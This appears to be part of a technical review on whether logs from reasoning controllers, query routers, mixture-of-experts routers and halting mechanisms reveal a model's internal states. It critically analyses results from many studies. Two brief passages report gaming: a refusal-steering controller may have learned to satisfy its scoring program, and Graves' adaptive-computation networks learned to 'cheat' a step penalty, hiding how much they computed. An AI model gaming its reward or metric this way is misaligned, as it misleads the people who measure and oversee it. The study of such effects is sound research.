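Wen and colleagues also replaced MetaCtrl with each of five general-purpose language models, while the DeepSeek model still did the reasoning. Like MetaCtrl, all five chose "continue" more often and "stop think" less often on harder problems. This is some evidence that the trend comes from the problems or the reasoning text, though the models were all instructed to prioritize a correct answer, which could also explain it. But as difficulty rose, GPT-5.6-Luna used "fast think" much more, while Qwen3.8-Max shifted toward "skip think". On another mathematics competition, AMC, the DeepSeek model was right 73.5% of the time on its own, 68.7% when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash controlled it and 48.8% when Qwen3.8-Max did.

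On GPQA, four of the five controllers raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy. GPT-5.6-Luna cut the total text by 69%, and accuracy rose from 32.8% to 38.9%. Under MetaCtrl, it reached 42.4%. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to help this model on GPQA under quite different controllers. This inference rests on the effect of the interventions, as their frequency is a poor guide to the benefit. MetaCtrl intervened more on Qwen3-14B than on the DeepSeek model, but raised its GPQA accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 9.6 for the DeepSeek model.

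The researchers also trained versions of MetaCtrl with different rewards. They report how much each version shortened the text, not how often it intervened, but the two should be related because every intervention is meant to shorten the text. All four versions below had the same penalty for a wrong answer.

| Reward for a right answer | Largest bonus for shortness | Text saved, AIME | Text saved, GPQA |
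|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 56.2% | 72.6% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 44.2% | 58.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 23.3% | 9.9% |

The reasoning model is the same in every row, yet the controller shortens GPQA answers by anywhere from 9.9% to 72.6%. It shortens GPQA answers more than AIME answers with the usual reward (the second row), but less than AIME answers with the largest reward for correct answers.

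Where the controller makes its decisions also has a large effect. When it decided at transition words instead of paragraph ends, the text shrank by 65% to 84%, and accuracy fell on most benchmarks. When it decided every 300 tokens, the text grew longer on all five benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues interpret the intervention rate as a measure of "control demand" and conclude that neither difficulty, length of reasoning nor model size alone determines this demand. That conclusion is reasonable as a description of MetaCtrl's behaviour. Going from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-14B lowered the rate on AIME and raised it on GPQA, so size alone can't predict it. But "demand" suggests a need that belongs to the model and the task, which should not depend on how the researchers weighted the reward. The reversal in the table suggests that MetaCtrl's behaviour does depend on that weighting. "Intervention rate" is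 a safer term, stated together with the controller and the reward.

They also suggest that MetaCtrl responds to the reasoning as it develops. This is plausible because MetaCtrl reads the text, but average rates for whole benchmarks are weak evidence for it, since a controller that responded only to the wording of the problem could produce the same averages. One test would be to shuffle the order of the actions in each run while keeping the number of each action the same. If accuracy and length did not change, the timing of the interventions would not matter much, and the log would contain little evidence about the model's state at each one.

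### Choosing one internal feature per token

MetaCtrl chooses whether to intervene, but the controller in *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) intervenes at every token. Its intervention rate is always 100%, so any information about the model's internal states must come from which interventions it chooses.

The controller uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and researchers label it based on the text that activates it most. Most of the experiments use Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer. At each token, a small network reads the activations at one layer and scores every feature. The controller then steers with the direction of the highest-scoring feature, always at the same strength. Reinforcement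 learning trains the small network with a reward for the final output, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A mask limits which features the controller can choose. Each answer starts with a small set, such as the features that are active most often. Any other feature that becomes active on its own joins the set for the rest of that answer. The mask is meant to stop the controller from settling on the same few features.

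On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the controller raised accuracy by about 3 points over three training runs. Most of that gain came from the format of the answers, because Gemma sometimes printed an asterisk or a blank instead of A, B, C or D. In a comparison using one training run, it scored 51.5% without help, 55.19% when the researchers restricted its output to the four letters, and 55.55% with the controller. The restriction accounts for 3.69 of the 4.05 points, or 91%. The remaining 0.36 points is small, given that the controller's scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 points between training runs. Many of the features the controller chose may only have made the model print a letter, so a log of them could easily be mistaken for a record of the knowledge the model uses to answer.

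Cho and colleagues also compared simpler ways of choosing a feature. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information, and HarmBench tests whether it refuses harmful requests. Higher scores are better on both.

| How the feature is chosen | BBQ, ambiguous questions | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.17% | 41.46% |
| At random | 58.36% | 45.35% |
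| At random, with the mask | 60.16% | 46.96% |
| The most active feature | 59.94% | 48.03% |
| Trained controller, without the mask | 62.55% | 48.67% |
| Trained controller, with the mask | 65.86% | 49.12% |

On HarmBench, choosing the most active feature needs no training and gives 86% of the full controller's gain, and random features give about half. The same program was used to reward refusals in training and to score them in the test, so the controller may partly have learned to satisfy that program. The evidence for the trained choices is stronger on BBQ. The simpler methods gave no improvement there, while the full controller gained 5.69 points, with a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs, so its choices do seem to contain information about what helps the model.

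The labels are a weak guide to what a chosen feature does. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a feature labelled as mathematical expressions or equations corrected one wrong answer and made ten right answers wrong, while a feature linked to the word "vice" corrected eleven and made four wrong. Cho and colleagues picked these as clear examples of helpful and harmful features, so the counts are not typical, but they also conclude that a feature's effect is hard to predict from its label alone. Someone who reads the log as a list of concepts the model needed would often be wrong.

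### Does varied selection reflect a complex task?

Cho and colleagues measure how varied the controller's choices are by their entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the share of choices that went to feature i. H is zero if the controller always picks the same feature and grows as it spreads its choices over more of them. The paper takes the differences between benchmarks as confirmation that the controller adapts to the complexity of the task. The next table sets the entropies beside other differences between the experiments. XSTest consists of harmless requests that sound harmful.

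| Benchmark | Entropy | Tokens generated | Layer | Accuracy without steering | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.70 | up to 1,024 | 20 | 54.6% | 1.0 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 5.48 | 1 | 25 | 30.3% | 0.2 points |
| XSTest | 4.76 | 32 | 12 | 86.4% | 1.3 points |
| HarmBench | 2.94 | 32 | 21 | 41.5% | 7.7 points |

With natural logarithms, the entropy for GSM8K matches an even choice among about 800 features, and the entropy for HarmBench matches an even choice among 19. But GSM8K answers can be 32 times as long, which gives the mask much more time to admit new features. The appendix cites both long answers and complexity to explain the high values. Although the layers are almost the same for the two benchmarks, comparing them can't separate the effect of complexity from the effects of answer length and the mask.

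Length doesn't fully explain the differences in entropy, since XSTest and HarmBench both use 32 tokens but their entropies differ considerably. The layer may also matter. The controller worked at layer 12 for one and layer 21 for the other, and the paper reports that diversity falls with "policy layer depth", which appears to mean the layer at which the controller acts. MMLU-Pro has a high entropy even though each answer is a single token, which gives the mask no time to grow. Its questions come from many subjects, so the entropy may reflect how much the questions differ. HarmBench prompts are all harmful requests and may require similar features.

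The paper has no separate measure of complexity to compare with the entropy. If we use accuracy without steering as the measure, MMLU-Pro is the hardest of the four benchmarks for Gemma but has only the second-highest entropy, and HarmBench is the second hardest but has the lowest. Entropy may instead depend on how much steering affects the score. The controller's choices vary least on HarmBench, where steering had by far the largest effect. Where few features affect the reward, training may do little to favor any of them, so the controller's choices may stay scattered. High entropy would then mean that the controller had learned little. To test the claim about complexity, researchers could turn off the mask, fix the layer and the number of tokens, and compare easy and hard problems from the same benchmark.

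Cho and colleagues tested a related prediction. They had diagnosed the controller's selection as too narrow on HarmBench, but not on MMLU or XSTest, so they relaxed the mask, let the controller choose several features at once and encouraged it to explore more in training. HarmBench scores rose in all three runs, by 4.2 points on average, while average scores fell by 3.2 points on MMLU and 0.7 on XSTest. This fits the diagnosis, which concerns the controller rather than Gemma, but stronger steering could also explain it, because adding several features at once pushes the activations harder. Steering at several layers at once raised the HarmBench score to 87%.

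### How many tokens need steering

A *base model* has learned only to continue text, while a *thinking model* has had further training to reason at length before it answers. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform. Part of their evidence is that steering a small share of the base model's tokens recovers most of the thinking model's advantage.

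The method has four steps:

1. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, according to the thinking model's activations.
2. The researchers run the thinking model's text through the base model and find the tokens where the two models predict different continuations. For each category, they train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the thinking model's next token.
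3. When the base model solves a new problem, the thinking model reads along. If both predict the same next token, the system writes it. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations determine the category, and the controller adds the matching vector to the base model. Another small network sets the strength.
4. The researchers calculate the share of the accuracy gap that steering closes: (steered − base) / (thinking − base).

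In one case, the base model Qwen2.5-32B scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the steered version 95.5% and the thinking model 97.2%, so steering closed about 94% of the gap. The researchers tested four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, four trained by *distillation* (on text from a stronger model) and one trained by both methods. Over three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed 76% of the gap on average for the reinforcement-learning models. The abstract reports 11% for distillation. The four distilled models average 8.5%, and the figure reaches 11% only when the model trained by both methods is included, but this makes little difference to the contrast with reinforcement learning.

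Results varied widely around the 76% average. For the 7B and 32B reinforcement-learning pairs, steering closed about 88% to 94% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of competition problems. The highest figure, 107%, comes from a model with half a billion parameters, where the gap was less than 10 points.

For the reinforcement-learning pairs, the controller steered about 5% to 12% of tokens. The controller steers wherever the two models' predictions differ, so this rate measures how similar the predictions are. A low rate therefore doesn't establish that the base model is already competent. The results for Qwen2.5-32B, which the researchers paired with three thinking models, show this.

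| Thinking model paired with Qwen2.5-32B | Training | Tokens steered | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 12% | 49–94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 23–24% | 13–32% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 22–29% | 14–29% |

The base model is the same in all three rows, so its competence can't explain why the share of tokens steered doubles. That share also doesn't rank different base models by ability. The controller steered 5% to 7% of tokens for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which scored 25% to 29% without steering, and about 12% for Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 61% to 70% without steering. The evidence for a base model's competence is the accuracy recovered with steering, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the recovered accuracy comes from the steering itself.

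### What the vectors and the timing supply

For two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, Venhoff and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and measured how much of the gap steering still closed on GSM8K and MATH-500. A negative figure means the steered model did worse than the base model alone.

| Version of the system | 1.5B pair | 32B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | about 77% | about 77% |
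| Random category | 20–28% | 20–28% |
| Random directions instead of the trained vectors | −28% | −13% |
| Random positions | −8% | 28% |

(The paper gives a range of 20% to 28% for the two pairs with random categories.) The trained vectors are essential, since random directions made both models worse. The timing is essential for the smaller model and accounts for well over half of the larger model's gain. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from just any disturbance to the base model.

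The thinking model contributes to both parts, however. The vectors come from training on its next tokens. During the test, it also checks every token, signals whenever it would write something else, and indicates what kind of step should come next. If the base model then solves the problem, it has done the algebra itself, but the thinking model has caught many of its mistakes.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors on a small share of tokens can't carry enough information to produce the right answers. The vectors are certainly too crude to dictate a solution word by word, but a rough calculation suggests that sparse steering alone doesn't rule out substantial help. Suppose the controller steers 12% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution and chooses among 15 categories each time. The choice of positions can carry up to about 530 bits and the choice of categories about 470,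 for a total of about 1,000. Specifying a whole number from 0 to 999 takes about 10 bits. The 1,000 bits are an upper limit, and most of that capacity probably has nothing to do with the answer, but the signal could still carry a lot of guidance about where the base model is going wrong.

Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B scored slightly lower than Qwen2.5-7B on all three benchmarks, which is surprising for a model more than four times as large. Base models often ramble or fail to finish, and the researchers limited each answer to 2,048 tokens. If steering mainly helped the 32B model set out its work and reach a conclusion, accuracy would rise sharply without any new reasoning. That would still support the view that the base model already had the ability, but it would weaken the more specific claim that what the model lacked was knowing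 when to check a result or set a subgoal.

A study by Ward and colleagues (2025), cited by Venhoff and colleagues, makes the general conclusion more plausible. It found that a very small change to a model's parameters recovered 73% to 90% of a thinking model's performance. Such a small change is unlikely to add much mathematical knowledge, so the original model probably already had most of the ability.

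A stricter experiment would let something that can't solve the problems decide when to steer. The controller could steer wherever the base model's token probabilities are spread out, or it could use a small classifier trained to predict from the base model's activations where the two models tend to disagree. If steering still closed most of the gap, the base model would need only a simple cue. If most of the gain disappeared, much of the steered model's competence would have come from the thinking model's judgement about when to steer.

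So far, the results suggest that these base models can carry out many of the steps in a solution when a trained thinking model chooses which kind of step to take and when. The low figures for distilled models don't establish that their base models lack the necessary steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have failed to find good vectors for them.

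## Routers that choose between models or experts

A company that routes queries between a cheap model and an expensive one has a log of the queries it escalated. People tend to read an escalation as a sign that the cheap model could not have answered the query. *VDAR-Router* (Tang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) describes early routers in a way that fits this reading, as assigning simpler queries to a cheap model and more complex ones to a stronger model. If the reading is right, harder queries should go to more capable models.

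### Six commercial routers

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* tests this on six commercial routers in 14 settings. The researchers sent each router the same 800 queries and recorded which model it chose. The queries came from benchmarks in eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam. Separately, the researchers had 26 models answer the queries and defined a query's difficulty as the share of those models that failed it. They measured each model's ability with a published index of benchmark scores.

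Their measure of association is *Goodman-Kruskal gamma*. Take any two queries that differ in difficulty and went to models of different ability. The pair is concordant if the harder query went to the abler model, and discordant if it went to the weaker one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma is 1 if the harder query always went to the stronger model, −1 if it always went to the weaker one, and 0 if the two happened equally often. A gamma of +0.20 means that the harder query went to the stronger model in 60% of pairs.

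No router's choices exceeded +0.20. The next table gives a range when a router's results differ between settings. "Source" measures how closely the choice of model is linked to the benchmark a query came from, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (the benchmark fully determines the choice). "Length" is the gamma between the typical length of answers to a query and the average cost of the chosen model.

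| Router | How it chooses | Difficulty (γ) | Source | Length (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | The models its users called most for such tasks in the past week | −0.16 to +0.08 | 0.49 to 0.60 | −0.24 to +0.08 |
| Azure | Estimated quality of the result | +0.10 to +0.18 | 0.36 to 0.37 | −0.19 to +0.01 |
| Not Diamond | Estimated quality and cost | −0.12 to +0.07 | 0.60 to 0.68 | −0.25 to +0.29 |
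| vLLM Semantic Router | The most accurate model for the query's category | +0.15 | 0.79 | +0.10 |
| Nadir | Estimated quality and cost, in two or three tiers | +0.12 | 0.39 to 0.45 | +0.63 to +0.71 |
| Orca | Learns from traffic which models do well | +0.05 | −0.01 | +0.04 |

The association with difficulty was clearly positive in only four settings and clearly negative in two others, where harder queries tended to go to weaker models. The second column explains part of this. An escalation by OpenRouter is mainly evidence about what its customers have been using, and vLLM's router makes one choice per category, so it can't respond to the difficulty of a single query.

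Every router except Orca followed the query's source. The overall gamma was lower than it should have been if this were a crude way to follow difficulty, given that some benchmarks are much harder than others. Among queries from the same source, gamma averaged between −0.12 and +0.21, and in most settings it was indistinguishable from zero.

Harder queries tend to have longer answers (γ = +0.52), so a router that responded to difficulty should choose more expensive models for queries with long answers. In five settings, the routers chose cheaper models for those queries, which is further evidence against the natural reading that routers respond to difficulty.

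Gamma counts a switch between two nearly equal models as heavily as a switch from the weakest to the strongest. That could hide a real pattern in a router with a large pool, such as Orca, which used 96 models. But it can't explain the gamma of just +0.12, with a margin of error of 0.14, for Nadir's two-tier version, which chose between two models of very different ability. Each model also answered each query only once, and a query's difficulty for 26 models is not quite its difficulty for the cheap model in a particular pool. These problems add noise, but they are unlikely to make a strong relationship look this weak.

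### How scoring by cost and accuracy rewards these choices

Developers usually judge a router by how much accuracy it delivers for its cost, so many routers escalate a query when the expected gain in accuracy is worth more than the extra cost. As the Rasch calculation showed, this rule favours moderately hard queries over the hardest ones. It also favours queries with short answers, because long answers cost more but count the same towards accuracy.

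Suppose a cheap model has a 75% chance of answering one query correctly, an expensive model has a 95% chance, and escalating the query to the expensive model costs one cent more. On a second query, the chances are 50% and 90%, but the answer is long, so escalating costs ten cents more. If a cent is worth 0.05 right answers, the net gain from escalating is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 for the first query and 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 for the second. The router therefore escalates only the first query, even though the cheap model is more likely to answer that one correctly.

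In the study, escalating the fifth of queries with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy at a cost of $1.03 per 1,000 queries. Escalating the hardest fifth instead raised accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points and cost more than 60 times as much.

Sources differ in answer length and average difficulty, and a router can identify a source far more easily than it can assess a single query. The researchers trained several difficulty predictors on the activations of Qwen3.5-27B. The selected predictor had a gamma of 0.59 between predicted and actual difficulty when its training data covered all eight categories, but only 0.12 on categories left out of training. Within single sources, the drop was smaller, from 0.39 to 0.28. The predictor had therefore mostly learned the average difficulty of each source, and was less able to rank queries within a source.

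They then built a router that sends queries above a threshold of predicted difficulty to Claude Opus 5 and the rest to Gemini 3.7 Flash. Its gamma for difficulty was +0.20 to +0.40, depending on the budget, and higher within sources. An escalation by this router is some evidence that the query is hard, but poor evidence that the cheap model would fail where the expensive one would succeed. On queries that at least half of the 26 models failed, Opus 5 led by 7.2 points, with a margin of error of 7.6. For the same reason, the router was no more accurate than random routing at the same cost, even though it detected difficulty better than any of the commercial routers.

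### Routers that learn overall rankings

The commercial routers might be badly built, or their developers might have designed them to route by something other than difficulty. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 routing methods, most from research papers, under identical conditions on five benchmarks. The five best methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. The best configurations were still 11 to 29 points less accurate than an *oracle*, a hypothetical router that always picks a model with a correct answer if there is one.

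To see why, the researchers separated out the hard queries. On their own benchmark, which has nine candidate models, a query is hard if at most three of them answer it correctly. Hard queries made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the shortfall from the oracle (53% to 81% across the five benchmarks). The correct answers to these queries came from many different models, so a router that could match models to queries should have spread its choices more widely. Instead, each router used the models at almost the same rates as on all queries and chose the model with the best overall record far more often than any other.

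Training a router for accuracy can lead it to send every query to the same model. Suppose model A answers 80% of queries correctly and model B 70%, and nothing in the wording shows which queries suit B. The best policy is then to send every query to A, so the log will show A even for queries that B could answer.

Leading routers also chose different models for up to 70% of queries, yet the median difference in accuracy between them was only 0.3 to 0.6 points, because the queries that only one of two routers got right were split about evenly between them. If one router sends a query to a more expensive model and an equally accurate router doesn't, the first router's choice can't be strong evidence that the cheap model would fail.

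Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 queries, used a larger network to represent the queries and fine-tuned all of that network's parameters for routing. Eight routers improved by only 1.2 points on average and remained 13 points below the oracle.

Tang and colleagues tried to improve the router's input instead. In their system, a language model first writes an analysis of the abilities that a query demands, such as reasoning, coding or factual knowledge. The router finds the 30 past queries with the most similar analyses and picks the model with the best record on those, after subtracting a penalty for cost. On one benchmark it reached 75.0% accuracy and cost 43% less than always using the largest model, which reached 77.2%. On a set of human judgements about which of two models gave the better answer, it predicted the preferred model 60% of the time,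 compared with 53% for the best rival. These gains suggest that the analysis is useful, but it comes from the query alone, so the router's choice still rests on how well each model did on similar queries.

### Experts inside a network

When a router sends nearly all coding queries to one model, observers may also conclude that the model specialises in coding. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* reports only weak specialisation among its 26 models, whose results fit a single scale of ability well. But on an older and more varied set of models, routing by source beat routing by difficulty, so specialisation can matter in some pools.

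People draw the same conclusion about routers inside a network, where the word "expert" encourages it. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers contain a set of sub-networks, the experts. For each token, the router multiplies the activations h by a matrix P,

g = P h

which gives one score per expert. The highest-scoring experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, uses 4 of 32 experts at each layer. (Other internal routers decide how many layers process a token, which is a kind of stopping rule.)

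Unlike a query router, a router of this kind has access to the model's momentary states, because it receives the model's activations at every token. People often claim that an expert that mostly processes medical text holds medical knowledge, and that the model draws on this knowledge whenever it uses the expert.

### Routing and the geometry of activations

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's formula. For two tokens with activations h₁ and h₂,

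‖P h₁ − P h₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ × ‖h₁ − h₂‖

where ‖P‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any difference. Tokens with similar activations therefore get similar scores and usually the same experts. The researchers prove a tighter version, which counts mainly the directions in which activations actually vary, and confirm the pattern in five models. On this account, the router follows whatever similarities the rest of the network has already created.

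The reverse doesn't hold. The matrix reduces thousands of numbers to a few dozen scores, so tokens with very different activations can also get similar scores, and in the researchers' plots they often do. Two texts that share experts may have little else in common. (The paper's abstract calls similar activations necessary as well as sufficient for similar expert use, which these plots contradict.)

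*Self-Routing* (2026) supports the geometric account. It replaces the learned matrix with some of the activation values, used directly as expert scores. Small language models with this rule did about as well as models with a learned router, while random routing did substantially worse. The choice of expert therefore matters, but most of the information needed to make it is already in the activations.

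Wang and colleagues also tested whether expert use reflects what a text is about. They took solutions by 60 models to 30 competition mathematics problems, ran the texts through three mixture-of-experts models and compared the sets of experts that handled 80% of the tokens. Two solutions shared about 60% of their experts if they were to the same problem but by different models, or by the same model but to different problems. Solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more.

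The figure of 60% is hard to interpret on its own, because two random sets would overlap by about that much if each contained three-quarters of all experts, but by only about a third if each contained half. The comparison is more informative, because changing the problem lowered the overlap about as much as changing the author did. Content therefore affects routing, but someone who saw only the routing could easily mistake a difference in writing style for a difference in subject.

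A model's choice of experts can also depend on whether it is reading or writing. While gpt-oss-20b was reading its input, its later layers used nearly identical experts for a Humanity's Last Exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The experts differed once the model began to write its answer. The researchers then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. This hardly affected the model's predictions of prompts on four topics, but made its predictions of answers much worse. An analyst who looked only at prompts would have classed the other 20 experts as unnecessary. The researchers did not see a comparable effect in a model without reasoning training, so it may be limited to certain models.

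### What a single expert responds to

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, looked directly for the subject of each expert. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of labelled features, to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects a given expert. They then sorted the features' descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert's 20 features should fall into one cluster if the expert has a single subject, and into about 16.6 clusters if the features are a random assortment.

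The averages were 11.3 clusters for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for a smaller model, OLMoE-1B-7B. The experts are more coherent than chance but much closer to a random assortment than to a single subject. One expert, for example, responded both to a kind of instruction in C and C++ code and to herbs and spices. The test is somewhat harsh because a broad field such as medicine could easily occupy several of the 50 clusters. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert, which may break up groups of related features shared by several experts. Neither problem is likely to account for ten extra clusters.

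Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixture. First, subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, training includes *load balancing*, which pushes the router to use all experts about equally, since it otherwise tends to send most tokens to a few. If a training batch covers few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to use them equally.

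They also wrote a description of each expert from its features and had a language model use it to predict whether the router would select that expert in new passages. The score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictions scored 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Always predicting "selected" would score 0.26, and predictions from a list of each expert's most common tokens scored about 0.3. The descriptions are informative, but a short label such as "the medical expert" would leave out most of what they contain.

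### A testbed with a known good routing

Nobody knows the ideal routing for ordinary text, so it is hard to judge how specialised experts should be. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) created a case where a good routing is known. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, which allows a separate group of four for each language. A reference router sends tokens that clearly belong to one language to that language's group and leaves the rest, such as digits and punctuation, to be routed freely. Models with this router predicted text better than models with any of the learned routers tested.

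The researchers define *routing purity* as the largest share of an expert's language-specific tokens that comes from a single language, averaged over all experts. Purity would be about 12.5% if the router ignored language and 100% if every expert handled only one language.

Purity depended strongly on how much text the load balancing covered at once. When training balances the experts within each text, it pushes the router to spread a Thai article over all 32 experts, although the reference router would send its clearly Thai tokens to only four. When training balances over many texts, the Thai article can use its own four experts while articles in other languages use the rest. Across 98 configurations, this scope affected purity more than the balancing method did. In larger models, with 9.6 billion parameters and ordinary training data, a wider scope also led to better predictions, even though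 the experts were used just as evenly.

The same architecture and data can therefore produce specialist or generalist experts, depending on a training setting that many analysts never see. An expert's share of the tokens is even less informative about specialisation, because load balancing pushes every expert towards the same share. The reference router is only the best of those tested. The testbed is also an easy case, because a script identifies its language. If experts can fail to specialise even there, an analyst can't assume that they have specialised by subject in ordinary text.

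### Evidence for partial specialisation

Other studies find that experts do specialise, though less than the word "expert" implies. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports that a minority of experts strongly prefer one domain and most show little preference. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) finds a measurable preference for Hebrew or English in 56% of experts in one Qwen model, but in only about a quarter in a Nemotron model. Wang and colleagues accept that mathematical and general web texts tend to be routed to different experts, because their activations differ.

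Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, examined the neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output and selected the top 6.25% for each domain, such as medicine, code or Chinese text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. Each domain's neurons were spread over many experts but concentrated in some. Those experts received a share of that domain's tokens that was 4 to 26 percentage points larger than their share of other domains' tokens.

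Part of the link between neurons and routing is built into the method, because a neuron's score includes the weight that the router gives its expert. When the researchers corrected for how often each expert was used, the typical correlation fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38 but stayed positive in all six models. This explains how both sides of the debate can have good evidence. Experts serve several domains, but the router tends to send them inputs from the domains for which they hold more of the important neurons.

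Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, make a stronger claim. They argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX code, rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. A selected expert's output may be close to zero, so they label each expert from the passages where its output is largest. They report scores above 0.8 for most labels. When Lasy and colleagues ran this labelling method on their own test, it scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE. The tests differ a great deal. Herbst and colleagues drew their positive examples from each expert's strongest activity, and they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, for which always predicting "active" already scores 0.67. Both results could be right if an expert's largest contributions are narrow but the router also selects it for many other tokens. A log of selections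 would then be a poor guide to the expert's main function.

Random controls give mixed evidence on how much the choice of expert matters. In *UniPool*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) replaced the router with random choice in one layer from the deeper half of each of three models. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, though the other layers may have compensated. In *Self-Routing*, random choice clearly hurt performance. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) found that the directions typical of a token's selected experts explained more of its activations than those of comparable alternative experts. This held in all 18 combinations of model and layer, and the unexplained part was typically 28% larger for the alternatives. The experts' directions also overlapped heavily, so routers can choose well even among experts that don't have separate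 directions.

### What routing choices can support

Routing logs are most reliable as evidence of how developers built and trained the router. If vLLM's router sends coding queries to a model, that model had the highest coding accuracy in the router's data. If a mixture-of-experts model spreads every language over all its experts, its training may have balanced the use of experts over too little text at a time.

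A log can also support claims about average success by category, if someone measures that success. The log contains only the chosen model's answers, so to learn whether the cheap model does worse on escalated queries, an engineer has to run it on a sample of escalated queries and a sample of the others. The engineer should compare the two samples within each source, because otherwise a router that escalates everything from one hard benchmark would appear to detect difficulty in individual queries.

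A router's choice can support a claim about a model's internal state on a particular query only if the router's input includes something the model produced while working on that query. Lu and colleagues suggest using partial outputs or a confidence estimate from a first attempt. A cascade can use the cheaper model's whole answer.

Routers inside a network already have such an input, but their logs don't record what each expert contributed. To argue that an expert holds medical knowledge, a researcher could switch it off and check whether this harms medical answers more than other answers, and more than switching off another expert that is used equally often. Even a positive result would show only that the expert takes part in medical answers, since it could be just as important for answers about another subject, such as herbs and spices.

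## Stopping rules, halting depth and reasoning length

Internal stopping decisions might be better evidence of a model's state than a query router's choices, because routers, like steering programs, work from outside the model. A halting head reads the model's activations partway through the computation, and a reasoning model ends its reasoning by generating a token.

### Adaptive Computation Time

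The idea of letting a network choose how long to compute is older than the Transformer. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state at each item. His method lets the network update its state several times before it moves on. After the nth update, a halting unit computes a number between 0 and 1 from the state sₙ:

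hₙ = σ(W sₙ + b)

Training sets W and b. The network moves on to the next item once h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ reaches 0.99. Without a cost for time, it would tend to compute for as long as possible, so training minimises

prediction error + τ × computation used

where the researcher chooses the time penalty τ.

Graves trained such networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia articles. The networks took extra steps at the spaces between words, and more at commas and full stops. He suggested that this pattern reflected structure in the text, and that the networks used the extra steps to predict the next word or clause. He also suggested that step counts could help locate boundaries in other kinds of data.

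The network's predictions were very uncertain at the digits of two ID numbers in one passage, but it took no extra steps there. Graves found this unsurprising, because no amount of computation helps to predict a random digit. The step count therefore tracked how much computation could help rather than how uncertain the predictions were, so a low count here did not indicate confidence.

The evidence for the structural interpretation is limited. Each published plot of this behaviour comes from a single network, and networks with the method predicted Wikipedia text about as well as networks without it, so the extra steps at full stops may have improved the predictions only a little.

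Graves also used artificial tasks whose difficulty he could control. When networks added numbers, their step count rose roughly in line with the number of digits, as one would expect from an efficient method. On a logic task, however, some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate, the easiest input. Networks trained with the same low penalty took widely varying numbers of steps to determine correctly whether a list contained an odd number of ones. When the penalty was too high, the number of steps barely changed as the lists got harder, and errors rose sharply. The step count therefore depends on the penalty and the method a network learns, as well as on the difficulty of the input.

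In a variant of the method, Graves treated hₙ as the probability of stopping at that step and penalised the expected number of steps. The networks learned to set the first value just below the stopping threshold and keep the next ones at zero. This put nearly all the probability on the first step, so the expected number was low even though the networks ran for many steps. They also made their late activations so large that they dominated the output despite their tiny weights. Graves described this as learning to "cheat". An analyst who relied on the expected number of steps would have greatly underestimated how much these networks computed.

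### A limit fixed in advance

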